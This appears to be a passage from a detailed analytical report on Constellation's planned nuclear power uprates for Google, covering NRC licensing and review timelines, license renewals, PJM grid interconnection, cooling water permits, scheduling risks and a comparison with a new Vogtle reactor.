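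Neither change would let Constellation raise Limerick's heat output without an amendment, because the license would still contain the power limit. The second might shorten the preparation. Under the present rule, an owner may need an amendment just to use newer computer models, which often give less pessimistic results than the ones in a plant's safety report.

Another part of the proposal, which could matter more for large uprates, would let owners propose risk-based or performance-based alternatives to some fixed safety limits on quantities such as temperature and pressure. An owner whose accident analysis came close to a limit could then ask the NRC to judge the plant by a different standard. That might allow more power from the same equipment, but it would make the review harder because the staff would have to assess both the new standard and the plant's compliance with it.

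The public could comment until August 31, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). NRC chairman Ho Nieh said he expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Owners who file later in 2027 might be able to use it.

The agency also proposed in July to shorten its environmental rules, partly by removing passages that repeat the National Environmental Policy Act, the law they implement, as ExchangeMonitor (2026) reported. The act would still apply to uprates.

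The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a final rule that took effect in May, probably makes no difference to the Constellation uprate. The NRC must hold mandatory hearings even if nobody asks, as it does before allowing construction of a new reactor. For an uprate, it holds a hearing only if someone requests one and the licensing board agrees.

### UPRISE and the 5-gigawatt goal

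Executive Order 14302, also from May 2025, directed the Energy Department to facilitate 5 gigawatts of uprates at existing reactors by 2030. The department's program for this is called UPRISE. The department can support research and lend money, but it cannot authorize a reactor to run at higher power.

The 5-gigawatt goal may or may not include restarts of closed plants. The passage of the order that Fidlow quotes mentions only uprates, but Peterson Corio describes the goal as covering restarts too. Counting restarts would make the goal much easier to reach, since Crane alone would supply 835 megawatts.

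The goal looks unreachable by 2030 with uprates alone. The applications that the NRC expected as of March total about 2,400 MWe, and some of them aren't due until after 2030. Efficiency upgrades, which aren't on the agency's list, would add to that, but they would have to supply more than half of the goal. *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan* (Patel, 2026) puts the uprates covered by the department's conditional loan to Constellation at 1.1 gigawatts, which is 22 percent of the goal. However, Constellation has until the end of 2032 to finish the ones for Google.

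### How much faster the reviews should be

Delay is expensive once an owner has bought the equipment. If Limerick's 343-megawatt uprate were a year late, Constellation would lose about 2.7 million megawatt-hours of output. Fidlow points out that slow reviews also leave a plant fewer years to earn back the investment. The NRC has seen most of the technical questions before, so starting each review from scratch wastes effort.

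A faster review brings power sooner only if the review is delaying the project. Fidlow found that equipment backlogs can last five years or more and that suppliers often determine when an uprate can finish. Constellation can order turbines while the NRC reviews its application. If the turbines take four years, cutting the review from two years to one may not change the finishing date, although it would give the company an earlier and more certain answer.

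Fidlow's main worry about the NRC is its capacity to review applications. The agency has lost staff and knowledge since it last approved a large uprate, and it is about to receive dozens of uprate applications along with requests for longer fuel cycles, license renewals and new reactors. Fidlow sees a significant risk of a backlog, which would directly affect Constellation because its applications would compete with other companies' for the same specialists.

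In June 2024 the NRC issued guidelines for keeping the same review teams from one uprate to the next so that they could apply what they learned, according to the agency's web page on review readiness. It also asked owners for their filing plans so that it could hire and schedule staff in advance. These steps should help most with later applications, because the first few will still go to teams that may never have completed an EPU review together.

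Fee caps could make that problem worse. A reviewer who finds an unexpected result needs time to ask about it, and once fees reached the cap, the agency would pay for the extra time itself. The staff could still refuse an application or miss the target, but they would have a financial reason to avoid both. A 6-month target is easy to defend for an MUR that stays within existing accident analyses, but for the first EPUs in almost a decade, the NRC would do better to treat 12 months as a goal it can miss.

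Leaving out the advisory committee is harder to justify on grounds of speed. According to NEI, the committee would complete any review within the NRC's own 12 months, so skipping it saves work but won't necessarily speed up the decision. The committee did not foresee the steam dryer failures at Quad Cities, and it could miss the next unexpected problem. But its members don't work for the staff whose evaluation they check, and they question both the staff and the owner at public meetings. For uprates as large as those likely at Limerick and LaSalle, the committee's review seems worth the extra work.

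## License renewal, grid connection and cooling water

A higher power limit doesn't change when a reactor's license expires. If Google's 20-year term starts when the uprates are finished, between 2028 and 2032, it will end between 2048 and 2052. Only one of the 12 reactors at the six plants has a license that lasts until 2048. Constellation also needs PJM's agreement to send the extra power into the grid, and plants that release more heat may need new permits for their cooling water.

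### When the licenses expire

American reactors start with a 40-year license. Constellation's *Nuclear License Renewal* attributes that figure to the period over which utilities paid off their investments, not to any technical limit. All 12 reactors have since had one 20-year renewal. To run past 60 years, each needs a subsequent license renewal from the NRC, which would extend the limit to 80 years.

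The dates below come from the NRC's list of operating units, *Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors*. Those for Salem come from the agency's pages *Salem Nuclear Generating Station, Unit 1* and *Salem Nuclear Generating Station, Unit 2*. The third column assumes a contract from the start of 2030 to the end of 2049.

| Reactor | License expires | Contract years covered, out of 20 | Expiry after a subsequent renewal |
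|---|---|---|---|
| Quad Cities 1 and 2 | December 14, 2032 | 3.0 | 2052 |
| Salem 1 | August 13, 2036 | 6.6 | 2056 |
| Salem 2 | April 18, 2040 | 10.3 | 2060 |
| LaSalle 1 | April 17, 2042 | 12.3 | 2062 |
| LaSalle 2 | December 16, 2043 | 14.0 | 2063 |
| Limerick 1 | October 26, 2044 | 14.8 | 2064 |
| Byron 1 | October 31, 2044 | 14.8 | 2064 |
| Braidwood 1 | October 17, 2046 | 16.8 | 2066 |
| Byron 2 | November 6, 2046 | 16.8 | 2066 |
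| Braidwood 2 | December 18, 2047 | 18.0 | 2067 |
| Limerick 2 | June 22, 2049 | 19.5 | 2069 |

Limerick 2 can operate for 20 years under its present license if its part of the contract starts by June 2029. Every other reactor needs a subsequent renewal to do so, whatever the starting date. Based on the gains estimated earlier for each plant, about 70 percent of the electricity in a 2030–2049 contract would be generated under the present licenses.

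Quad Cities has the least time left on its licenses. The NRC's *Quad Cities Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*, updated in August 2026, confirms the December 2032 expiry, and *Quad Cities Nuclear Power Station, Unit 2* gives the same day. An uprate finished at the end of 2030 would run for only two years before then. At the Illinois average of $4.4 million per added megawatt, the construction cost would be about $280 per megawatt-hour over those two years, compared with $28 over 20 years. Constellation must be counting on a renewal, which would move the expiry to December 14, 2052. That leaves just enough time for 20 years of sales if they begin by December 14, 2032.

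An uprate doesn't extend a reactor's license, though uprates and renewals are easy to confuse. The *P3 New Generation One Pager* (2026), from the PJM Power Providers Group, a trade association, lists a 340-megawatt uprate at Limerick with the note "Extends life into 2040s." Constellation's *Limerick Clean Energy Center Fact Sheet* gives 2044 and 2049 as the plant's existing license expiration dates.

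### Who has applied for more time

The NRC's *Status of Subsequent License Renewal Applications*, updated in May 2026, shows no application yet for any of the six plants, though PSEG told the agency in March 2024 that it would apply for both Salem reactors between April and June 2027.

Constellation has told the NRC to expect five applications for plants that the agency doesn't name. One is due in early 2027, two in the first half of 2030 and two in mid-2034. The expiry dates of Constellation's licenses suggest which plants these are. Quad Cities expires first, in 2032, if we exclude reactors that already have a subsequent renewal or for which Constellation has applied or publicly announced plans. Calvert Cliffs in Maryland and FitzPatrick in New York follow in 2034, and LaSalle is next in 2042. So the 2027 application is probably for Quad Cities, and one of the 2034 applications may be for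 LaSalle.

A filing deadline also suggests a 2027 application for Quad Cities. Under NRC rules, an owner who files a complete application at least five years before a license expires may keep running the reactor past the expiry date until the agency decides. For Quad Cities, that deadline is December 14, 2027. An owner can still seek renewal later, as Constellation did for Ginna, in New York, with a little over three years left on the license, but needs an exemption to get the same protection.

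If Constellation keeps to these dates, it will have sold Google the uprated output for years before it learns whether LaSalle can run past 2043. It gave the NRC these plans in December 2023, almost three years before the Google deal, so it could still decide to apply sooner. NRC rules allow an application up to 20 years before a license expires, and both LaSalle reactors are already within that period.

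### How long a renewal takes

By May 2026 the NRC had completed 12 reviews of subsequent license renewals and granted all 12 renewals. The reviews took between just under 13 months, for Robinson in South Carolina, and 58 months, for Point Beach in Wisconsin, measured from receipt of the application.

The reviews for North Anna, Oconee, St. Lucie and Point Beach each took at least 46 months because of the same legal problem. In February 2022, the NRC's commissioners decided that the 2013 general environmental study the staff had been relying on did not cover operation beyond 60 years. The staff issued a replacement in August 2024.

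The decision also affected Constellation's Peach Bottom plant, which had received its subsequent renewal in March 2020. The NRC restored the plant's earlier expiry dates of 2033 and 2034 while it redid the environmental work. The new study covers one subsequent renewal, so the plants in Google's deal should avoid this delay.

The NRC now expects to decide within 12 months of accepting an application, and it met that schedule for Robinson and for Hatch in Georgia, according to Nuclear News' *NRC accepts Ginna SLR application as Constellation seeks 20-year extension* (2026). World Nuclear News' *PSEG to apply for second licence renewals for New Jersey plants* (2024) reported an expected wait of about two years for Salem. On either schedule, PSEG would have a decision by the middle of 2029, seven years before Salem 1's license expires. An application for Quad Cities in early 2027 could lead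 to a decision in 2028.

The safety review is mostly about aging. The owner has to show how it will manage slow damage to parts that are difficult or impossible to replace, including the reactor vessel, the concrete around it and miles of electrical cable. An uprate affects the vessel because neutrons from the core gradually make its steel more brittle, and a reactor at higher power produces more of them. If a reactor runs at 12 percent higher power for the last 35 of its 80 years, its vessel receives about 5 percent more neutrons over its lifetime, assuming the pattern of power across the core stays the same. An owner planning both an uprate and a license renewal can save work by using the higher power in the renewal analysis. PSEG could do this at Salem, where it is planning both.

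Given this record, the NRC seems unlikely to refuse a renewal. It is less certain what an old reactor will need to keep running. An owner may have to replace expensive equipment in a plant's seventh decade, and electricity prices may be too low to justify the expense. Google's contract makes that spending only a little easier to justify, because it covers the added megawatts and not the existing capacity, which produces most of each plant's output.

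### Why a running plant needs new rights from PJM

PJM's engineers studied how each plant affects the grid at the plant's present output. More output can overload a line that was adequate before, especially when another line fails. Suppose a plant sends 2,300 megawatts over three lines that can each carry 1,200. If one line fails, the other two carry 1,150 megawatts each and stay within their limits. If an uprate adds 170 megawatts, the same failure puts 1,235 megawatts on each remaining line, which exceeds the limit. Real power flows don't divide so evenly, so PJM models the whole network. It also checks whether the generators would stay in step with the grid after a fault.

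The owner asks for the right to send up to a set amount of power into the grid at any moment, and for capacity interconnection rights, which determine how much it may sell as capacity. PJM tests whether the network could deliver that power to customers when demand is high.

An owner may need only one of the two. In 2025, for example, several gas-fired units at Ladysmith in Virginia applied to PJM for 18 to 26 megawatts of capacity rights each, with no increase in the energy they could send out. Both matter for Constellation. Without capacity rights, it could still sell Google the added energy, but the uprates would do less to meet PJM's need for dependable supply.

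Connecting an uprate is usually quicker than connecting a new plant, because the switchyard and transmission lines already exist and the owner controls the land. The added power is small compared with a new plant's output, so the interconnection study is less likely to find that the grid needs a new line. If the study does find a problem, the owner may have to pay for the fix and wait for a transmission company to carry it out.

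### The four plants in the Reliability Resource Initiative

In early 2025 PJM gave projects that could be ready soon a one-time chance to apply to join a group of connection requests it was already preparing to study. According to PJM's *Reliability Resource Initiative Draws 94 Applications*, half of the 94 applications were for uprates and half were for new projects. That May, PJM (2025) chose 51 of them, including 39 uprates.

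*Reliability Resource Initiative Additional Summaries* (Bielak, 2025) lists every project by name or county. PJM selected four nuclear uprates, all at plants now in Google's deal.

| Plant | Year requested | Added energy (MW) | Added capacity rights (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byron | 2026 | 88.0 | 43.0 |
| Braidwood | 2027 | 130.0 | 57.6 |
| Salem | 2027 | 239.8 | 228.2 |
| LaSalle | 2029 | 169.0 | 174.1 |

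The 97 megawatts that Google is buying from Salem are almost certainly Constellation's share of an uprate more than twice that size. They are 42.5 percent of the 228.2 megawatts of capacity rights, and Constellation owns about 43 percent of the plant. The uprates in the deal would therefore add about 1,020 megawatts to the grid, and the reactor missing from the deal is very probably in Illinois.

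The LaSalle request seems to cover one reactor. The uprate would add 169 megawatts, for a maximum output of 1,360, so the present output is 1,191 megawatts, about what a single LaSalle reactor produces. If the other reactor gained as much, the plant would add 338 megawatts. That would leave 112 of Illinois's 450 megawatts for the other three plants, less than the 158 that Constellation expects from its turbine project at Braidwood and Byron.

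One LaSalle reactor may be getting a smaller uprate than the other, or part of the turbine project may be outside the Google deal. The reactor missing from the deal could also be at LaSalle, but the federal loan's total leaves little room for another 169 megawatts that Google isn't buying.

Constellation has requested rights to send another 218 megawatts of energy to the grid from Braidwood and Byron, well above the 158 planned from new turbines. Part of the difference may be seasonal. Plants produce more in winter, when their cooling water is colder, and an owner needs rights that cover the highest output. Constellation may also be leaving room for a later increase in the reactors' heat output.

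Selection put these projects in the study but didn't guarantee a connection. Each owner still has to accept the study's results, agree to pay for any grid work assigned to its project and sign a connection agreement. Enerdata's *PJM fast-tracks 51 gas-fired, nuclear and BESS projects (9.4 GW) (US)* reports that the projects joined a group called Transition Cycle 2 and that PJM expected 90 percent of them to be running by 2030.

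Limerick and Quad Cities appear on neither Bielak's list of selected projects nor the list of those PJM turned down. The trade group's list dates the announcement of Limerick's uprate to July 2025, two months after PJM made its choices, which may explain Limerick's absence. Constellation would have to enter both plants through PJM's regular process, and it isn't clear whether it has.

About half of Google's 890 megawatts was included in PJM's 2025 initiative. Limerick's 343 megawatts are most of the rest. Calvert Cliffs, which is to supply Amazon, isn't on either list. Walton (2026), in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*, puts the combined Google and Amazon expansions at almost 1.1 gigawatts, so more than half of that total must enter PJM's studies by another route.

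### Where the extra heat goes

In the earlier example of a 3,500 MWt unit, a 12 percent extended power uprate (EPU) raises the leftover heat, which the cooling water has to carry away, from 2,328 to 2,607 megawatts. At a plant that takes water from a river, passes it through the condenser once and returns it,

temperature rise = leftover heat / (water flow × specific heat of water)

Before the uprate, cooling water flowing at 45 cubic meters per second came out 12.4 degrees Celsius warmer than it went in. After the uprate, the same flow comes out 13.9 degrees warmer. The owner can avoid this extra warming by pumping 12 percent more water, but a stronger intake may trap more fish.

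In a cooling tower, warm water falls through rising air, and some of it evaporates, taking heat with it. More heat evaporates more water, so the plant has to take more from the river. Evaporation also leaves dissolved minerals behind, and the plant keeps them from building up by continuously discharging some of the water and replacing it.

The Clean Water Act requires a discharge permit, usually from the state, which can limit the temperature of the water as well as the chemicals in it. The NRC considers the effects on a river in its environmental review of an uprate, but it doesn't set the discharge limits. A state can allow warmer discharges than its standards normally permit if the owner shows that fish and other wildlife will remain protected.

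### Limerick and the Delaware basin

Limerick has cooling towers and stands beside the Schuylkill River, which flows into the Delaware. Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection issues the plant's discharge permit. The plant also needs approval from the Delaware River Basin Commission, a joint agency of four states and the federal government that controls large water withdrawals in the basin. The commission pays particular attention to water that evaporates, because towns downstream can't use it.

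The uprate would add roughly 460 to 700 megawatts of waste heat across Limerick's two reactors. The lower figure is for new turbines that raise efficiency by one percentage point, and the higher one is for no improvement in efficiency. If three-quarters of the heat leaves by evaporation, the cooling towers now evaporate about 34 million gallons a day at full power, and the uprate would add 3 to 5 million, or 10 to 15 percent.

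Constellation would need a change to the commission's approval if this took the plant above its present limits. The Schuylkill is lowest in dry summers, when the grid also needs the most power. Limerick already has other water sources for such periods, including Perkiomen Creek, which can be supplemented with water pumped from the Delaware. A tight limit could still force Constellation to reduce output on some of the days when the added megawatts are worth most.

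Salem uses the same basin more directly. It draws water from the Delaware estuary, passes it through the condensers and returns it warmer, so more reactor heat would raise either the discharge temperature or the flow. New Jersey issues the discharge permit, and the commission also has authority there.

### Braidwood and its lake

Braidwood uses an artificial lake for cooling instead of towers. Water passes through the condensers, loses heat as it travels around the lake and returns to the intake. The plant tops up the lake from the Kankakee River and discharges some water back to it. The Illinois Environmental Protection Agency issues the discharge permit, and no interstate commission has a role like the one on the Delaware River.

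*As data centers seek more power, Constellation launches nuclear plant upgrades* (Marlin, 2026), a repost of a news story about a tour of the plant, reports that the plant draws 100,000 gallons of water a minute from the lake. That can't be the whole flow, because the two reactors have to get rid of almost 5,000 megawatts of heat, enough to warm that much water by nearly 190 degrees Celsius. The figure probably refers to one pump or one part of the system.

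New turbines at Braidwood would turn about 40 more megawatts of each reactor's existing heat into electricity. The plant would then produce around 1.6 percent less waste heat, so slightly less heat would go into the lake. As long as Constellation doesn't also raise the reactors' thermal power, it should not need a higher temperature limit.

LaSalle also uses a cooling lake, but an EPU there would add heat to it. If the 169 megawatts in the PJM request came entirely from added reactor heat, that one reactor would send about 335 megawatts more heat into the lake. Safety equipment at both plants relies on lake water too, so the NRC limits how warm the water may be at the intake. Hot weather already brings the lakes closer to those limits, and warmer water makes the turbines less efficient.

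It isn't clear whether Constellation has asked to change the water permits at Limerick, Braidwood or LaSalle. Braidwood may not need a change. Whether Limerick needs one depends on how much unused allowance it has under its current permits.

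## When the added output reaches the grid

Constellation expects to deliver the first of Google's uprates by 2028, and the last is due by the end of 2032. The announcement gave no dates for individual reactors, so the output could arrive steadily over those years or mostly at the end.

Google's broader claims give a rough idea of the timing. Peterson Corio writes that the company's agreements for uprates and restarts will add more than 1,500 megawatts in all and should supply nearly 25 percent of the federal 5-gigawatt goal, or just under 1,250 megawatts, by the end of the decade. At least 250 megawatts must therefore come later. Some of that could be Georgia's 96 megawatts or part of a restarted plant, but most of it is probably Constellation's.

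### Application, approval, installation and operation

An uprate that raises a reactor's heat output has four important dates: when the owner applies, when the NRC approves, when crews install the equipment during a refueling outage, and when the reactor first runs at the new power. News reports often give a single year, but these dates can be far apart. The review of Limerick's small MUR uprate took just over a year. Quad Cities Unit 2 restarted three months after its uprate was approved, then ran at the new power for only about three months. Fort Calhoun received approval for an uprate but never used it.

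Crews can also install a flow meter or a turbine while the NRC is still reviewing the application, as long as the equipment itself doesn't need an amendment. The operator can then raise the power soon after approval, without another shutdown. This is harder with an EPU, because the fuel loaded at the last outage has to be able to sustain the higher power. An efficiency upgrade usually has only an installation date and an operating date.

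A contract can start before the added output reaches the grid. Meta's contract for the Clinton plant in Illinois begins in June 2027, but it covers the plant's whole output, most of which already exists. The years in PJM's list of selected projects are the ones owners requested. The list gives 2027 for Salem, but PSEG doesn't plan to apply to the NRC until the second quarter of that year. Salem's reactors are very unlikely to be producing more heat by the end of 2027, although new turbines could be running by then.

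The U.S. Department of Energy said in October that 94 percent of the 5-gigawatt goal "has been identified," meaning that it knows of projects that could supply that much, most of them unfinished. According to World Nuclear News, the department wants half of the 5 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Uprates that raise a reactor's heat can supply very little of that half, because the earliest application on the NRC's current calendar was due in the last quarter of 2026.

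### Uprates for Amazon, Meta and Walmart

Constellation has promised added output to three other large customers, and their reactors will need some of the same reviewers, suppliers and crews.

| Customer | Plant | Reactors | Added output (MWe) | Average per reactor (MWe) | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Six plants | 11 | 890 | 81 | PJM |
| Amazon | Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | 2 | 190 | 95 | PJM |
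| Meta | Clinton, Illinois | 1 | 30 | 30 | MISO |
| Walmart | Dresden, Illinois | 2 | 30 | 15 | PJM |

Constellation (2026) announced the Amazon agreement on September 30, six days before the Google agreement. The added output at Calvert Cliffs is about a tenth of what the plant produces now. If most of it comes from raising the reactors' thermal power, each reactor will need an extended power uprate (EPU).

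Calvert Cliffs also looks like a large construction job. World Nuclear News reports that the Google and Amazon agreements together led Constellation to invest more than $7 billion. Subtracting the $4.3 billion for Google leaves about $2.7 billion for Amazon's 190 megawatts. That is about $14 million per megawatt, three times the average for Google. The money probably pays for other replacements at the plant as well as the uprate.

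In June 2025, Constellation agreed to sell Meta 1,121 megawatts from Clinton for 20 years (Constellation, 2025). According to Constellation's *Central Illinois Rallies to Celebrate a New Era* (2025), Clinton's extra 30 megawatts will go to the neighboring grid run by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), so they can't be part of Google's 890.

Walmart's two 15-year terms at Dresden begin in 2029 and 2030. ANS reports that Constellation had already planned the uprate there but had not mentioned it publicly before the Walmart contract.

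### The NRC's calendar of expected applications

The newest edition of the NRC's calendar, from March 2026, names both Salem reactors and lists 12 unnamed others for which Constellation plans to apply.

| Expected application | Constellation, unnamed reactors | Salem |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 1 EPU | – |
| First quarter of 2027 | 2 MURs | – |
| Second quarter of 2027 | 2 MURs | 2 SPUs |
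| Fourth quarter of 2027 | 2 EPUs, 1 MUR | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2028 | 1 EPU | – |
| Second quarter of 2030 | 1 MUR | – |
| Third quarter of 2030 | 1 MUR | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2030 | 1 EPU | – |

Some of the 12 unnamed entries are probably for Calvert Cliffs, Clinton and Dresden, but others may be for Constellation's plants in New York. Google's deal also includes work that isn't on the calendar, such as the turbine project at Braidwood and Byron, so the 12 entries are not a reliable schedule for the deal.

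ANS tried to find Dresden's entries, assuming that its uprate is an MUR. They could be either the pair due in the first quarter of 2027 or the pair due in the second. The other pair might be for Quad Cities, which has never had an MUR. The single MUR due at the end of 2027 would fit Clinton, which has one reactor, although an MUR would supply less than 20 of the 30 megawatts promised to Meta. If these guesses are right, only two of the five MURs due in 2027 are for Google.

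The NRC also publishes the total heat it expects each year's applications to add, which helps identify which reactors the EPUs are for. For 2026 the total is 1,014 MWt from two EPUs, both of which the NRC had listed as Constellation's in its July 2025 edition. They average 507 MWt, or about 169 MWe. Calvert Cliffs, Clinton and Dresden are getting much smaller increases per reactor. Limerick is due to gain about 172 MWe per reactor, and Constellation's request to PJM for LaSalle was for 169.

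An increase of 507 MWt would bring a reactor at LaSalle or Limerick to about 122 percent of its original power. That is roughly the level at which the owner would have to add an analysis of fuel fragmentation, so Constellation may have chosen the size with that threshold in mind. LaSalle seems slightly more likely to be uprated first, because Constellation asked PJM for a 2029 connection there and in July 2025 was still looking for customers to support the Limerick uprate.

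The March calendar lists only one of the two EPUs included in the 2026 total. A second Constellation EPU no longer appears in the entries for late 2028, though that year's total still includes it. The NRC adjusted its heat totals for other changes, such as when the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas moved its application from 2026 to 2027, so it may have dropped these two rows by accident. In that case, Constellation still plans seven EPUs, not five. Constellation may also have changed its plans, perhaps deciding to uprate only one reactor at LaSalle, which is all that its PJM request seems to cover.

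The application for an extended power uprate (EPU) due at the end of 2030 matters most for Google's deadline. Constellation's three applications for that year total 554 megawatts thermal (MWt). The other two are for measurement uncertainty recapture uprates, which usually add 30 to 60 MWt each, so the EPU must account for roughly 430 to 490 MWt, or about 150 megawatts of electricity. If that reactor were in the Google deal, about a sixth of the 890 megawatts would depend on an application filed two years before the deadline.

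An application for a single reactor probably isn't part of the deal, because all six plants in the deal have two reactors and owners usually apply for both at once. It is more likely to be for a plant with one reactor, such as FitzPatrick in New York.

The calendar is an uncertain guide because owners can change their plans at any time, and Constellation gave the NRC its dates before it signed with Amazon or Google. But 25 of the 30 entries in the July 2025 edition had the same dates eight months later. Wolf Creek's application slipped by nine months, and both of Constellation's entries and two for the Farley plant in Alabama disappeared. Another company, Vistra, added four reactors. This record is short and covers only the filing of applications, which is the easiest of the four dates to meet.

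### Working through the dates

The table below assumes that owners apply at the end of the quarter in which they told the NRC to expect an application. It also assumes that Salem refuels every 18 months and the reactors getting EPUs every 24, usually in spring or fall, when demand for power is lower. The slower case doubles the NRC's review targets of 9 months for an SPU and 12 for an EPU. The review of Peach Bottom's EPU took 23 months, so that case is not extreme.

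| Application | Approval on target | Next outage | Approval in twice the time | Next outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salem SPUs, mid-2027 | March 2028 | Spring 2028 to fall 2029 | December 2028 | Spring 2029 to spring 2030 |
| EPU, end of 2026 | December 2027 | Spring 2028 to fall 2029 | December 2028 | Spring 2029 to fall 2030 |
| EPUs, end of 2027 | December 2028 | Spring 2029 to fall 2030 | December 2029 | Spring 2030 to fall 2031 |
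| EPU, end of 2028 | December 2029 | Spring 2030 to fall 2031 | December 2030 | Spring 2031 to fall 2032 |
| EPU, end of 2030 | December 2031 | Spring 2032 to fall 2033 | December 2032 | Spring 2033 to fall 2034 |

Every application except the last can meet Google's deadline even if the review takes twice as long as planned. At Salem, an approval in March 2028 would come very close to a spring outage, so fall 2028 or 2029 is more realistic for at least one of the reactors.

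If Constellation files an EPU application at the end of 2030 and the NRC meets its review target, only 2032 is left for installation. A reactor that refuels every two years has about a 50% chance of having no refueling outage that year. In that case, Constellation would have to either install the equipment and load suitable fuel in 2031, before it had the amendment, or shut the reactor down specially for the work. If the review took 23 months, like Peach Bottom's, approval would arrive in November 2032. Constellation would then have about a month to raise the power in steps and check the equipment at each one.

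One of Limerick's reactors would lose about 834,000 megawatt-hours during a special 30-day shutdown. An additional 172 MWe would make that up in about 200 days. If the shutdown brought the uprate forward by a year, the reactor would generate more electricity overall, provided that crews could finish in a month and the fuel already in the core could support the higher power. Constellation would still avoid a special shutdown if it could, because electricity is worth more than average in summer and winter.

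The outage cycle makes the effect of a late review hard to predict. An approval that comes a month too late for an outage can delay a reactor's uprate by two years, but a month's delay has no effect if the next outage is a year away.

Judging roughly from the estimates for each plant, about half of Google's 890 megawatts could be available by the end of 2030, even with slow reviews. The turbine project at Braidwood and Byron should supply 158 megawatts, Salem 97, one LaSalle reactor 169 and an MUR uprate at Quad Cities about 31, for a total of 455. One Limerick reactor would raise that to 627. Going by Google's own figures, the total by then would be at most about 640 megawatts if everything due later is Constellation's. The two totals are close, but the match depends on several uncertain assumptions. The second half of the deal therefore relies heavily on Limerick.

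### Which uprate could be running in 2028

The first uprate will most likely be an efficiency upgrade at Braidwood or Byron. Constellation announced the turbine upgrades in 2023 and expected the first extra output as early as 2026 and all of it by 2029. It had begun work at Byron by October 2026. Neither plant has to wait for a change to its power limit, so a turbine installed in 2027 or 2028 could add output as soon as the reactor restarted.

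The first increase in Byron's output should come well before 2028. Unless the reactor producing it is the one outside Google's deal, Constellation may have chosen 2028 as a date it was sure to meet.

Other uprates could also be ready that year. If Constellation applies for an MUR at Quad Cities in early 2027 and the NRC meets its six-month target, the plant could run at higher power by 2028, adding only about 15 MWe per reactor. LaSalle or Limerick could have an EPU by then if Constellation files in 2026, the review takes a year, and the new equipment is ready for a 2028 outage. Each step is possible, but Constellation would take a considerable risk by promising Google a date that depended on all three.

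A successful first uprate in 2028 may therefore be little indication of whether the later ones will be on schedule. Installing new turbines at Braidwood would show that Constellation can manage that kind of work during an outage, but it wouldn't test whether the NRC can meet its new review targets. Most of the 890 megawatts will probably need NRC approval.

### What could cause delay

Equipment is probably the biggest risk to the schedule, given the backlogs of five years or more that Fidlow found. If Constellation ordered a turbine or transformer only after Google's signature in October 2026, a five-year backlog would delay delivery until October 2031. Crews would then have about a year to install it, and some reactors might not have an outage during that year.

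Constellation can avoid this by ordering early, which it must have done for anything due in 2028. The turbine project shows how long such work takes under fairly good conditions. Work at Byron started about three years after the announcement, and Constellation allowed six years in total to finish four reactors that need no new power limit. It has allowed about the same time for the Google deal, which covers 11 reactors and includes much more difficult changes. The turbine project is probably part of that deal, which would give Constellation a head start on some of the reactors.

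Competition for parts may get worse. The NRC's calendar lists 30 reactors, and 13 of the 18 that are not among Constellation's entries are due to apply for extended power uprates. Their owners will want high-pressure turbines, pumps and transformers in roughly the same years as Constellation. New gas plants and data centers also need transformers.

Labor is also scarce when Constellation needs it most. Peterson Corio expects the Google uprates to support about 7,200 construction jobs, and the Department of Energy estimates more than 10,000 for all the uprates covered by its proposed loan. Many of these jobs will involve specialized work, such as welding to nuclear standards or aligning a turbine shaft. Most refueling outages fall in the same few months, and a crew working at Limerick in April can't also be at LaSalle. Constellation will also need similar workers to restart Crane, now due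 in the second half of 2027.

Outage time varies from year to year. Constellation reported 86 days of planned refueling outages in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 41 a year earlier, according to ANS. Installing several large machines can lengthen an outage, and a reactor that stays shut loses its whole output, not just the planned increase. If the first reactor's outage overruns, Constellation may reasonably postpone the same work on the next one until it understands why.

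NRC reviews are unlikely to delay the turbine project, but a new question about vibration or the pumps could add months to the EPU reviews. PJM's studies could separately delay the uprates at Limerick and Quad Cities, which were not in its 2025 fast-track group.

A government shutdown can also stop a review. During a lapse in federal funding, the NRC posted a notice on its list of pending uprates that it had ceased normal operations. It exempted essential safety work and essential progress on certain critical activities, including those in Executive Order 14300, the 2025 order to speed up licensing. That exemption might protect an uprate review, but a long shutdown would still be a problem for an application with only a month or two to spare.

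Money is a smaller risk than it was when low electricity prices led owners to cancel earlier uprates. Google's contract gives Constellation a buyer for the output, and the federal loan program can cover up to 80 percent of eligible costs, according to World Nuclear News. Constellation's loan isn't final, though. The company still has to meet technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions, and it could postpone individual orders while it negotiates. Most suppliers won't reserve factory time without a deposit, so if Constellation waits for a cheaper loan, it could miss an outage when the equipment could have been installed.

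An uprate can also fall behind after it starts, as the steam dryer failures at Quad Cities showed. Constellation will have to watch for similar problems at LaSalle and Limerick. A reactor that reaches its new power in late 2032 will have little time to recover from a setback before Google's deadline.

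## Whether the uprates equal a new reactor and count as new supply

Google and Constellation say the uprates match a new large reactor and add supply at no cost to other customers. Peterson Corio calls the 890 megawatts "roughly the equivalent" of a new large reactor. According to World Nuclear News, the companies also compare the uprates to three or more small modular reactors, a comparison that fits designs of about 300 megawatts each.

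The best yardstick for a large reactor is Vogtle 3 or 4 in Georgia, the newest reactors in the United States, which entered service in 2023 and 2024.

| Measure | Google's uprates | One Vogtle reactor | Uprates as a share of Vogtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical output | 890 MWe | about 1,100 MWe | 81% |
| Output in a year | 7.25 million MWh | 9.0 million MWh | 81% |
| Capacity PJM would credit | 790 to 845 MW | about 1,045 MW | 76% to 81% |
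| Years of operation, with license renewals | about 31 | up to 80 | 39% |
| Lifetime output | about 228 million MWh | up to 717 million MWh | 32% |
| Construction cost before interest | $4,800 per kW | about $11,000 per kW | 44% |

Calling the uprates "roughly the equivalent" of a new reactor is a little generous on output, but fair. The comparison would be closer if it included PSEG's share of the gain at Salem, which Google isn't buying. The uprates would then add about 1,020 MWe, or 93 percent of a Vogtle reactor's output.

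The yearly figures assume that both run at 93 percent of their maximum output, as Constellation's nuclear fleet did in the second quarter of 2026, according to ANS.

### What PJM would count

When PJM works out whether the grid has enough capacity, it discounts each type of plant according to how dependably it runs when supply is tightest. In recent auctions it has credited nuclear plants with about 95 percent of their capacity, so the 890 megawatts would count as about 845. PJM credits an efficient new gas plant with only about three-quarters of its capacity, so one would need to be about 1,100 megawatts to earn the same credit.

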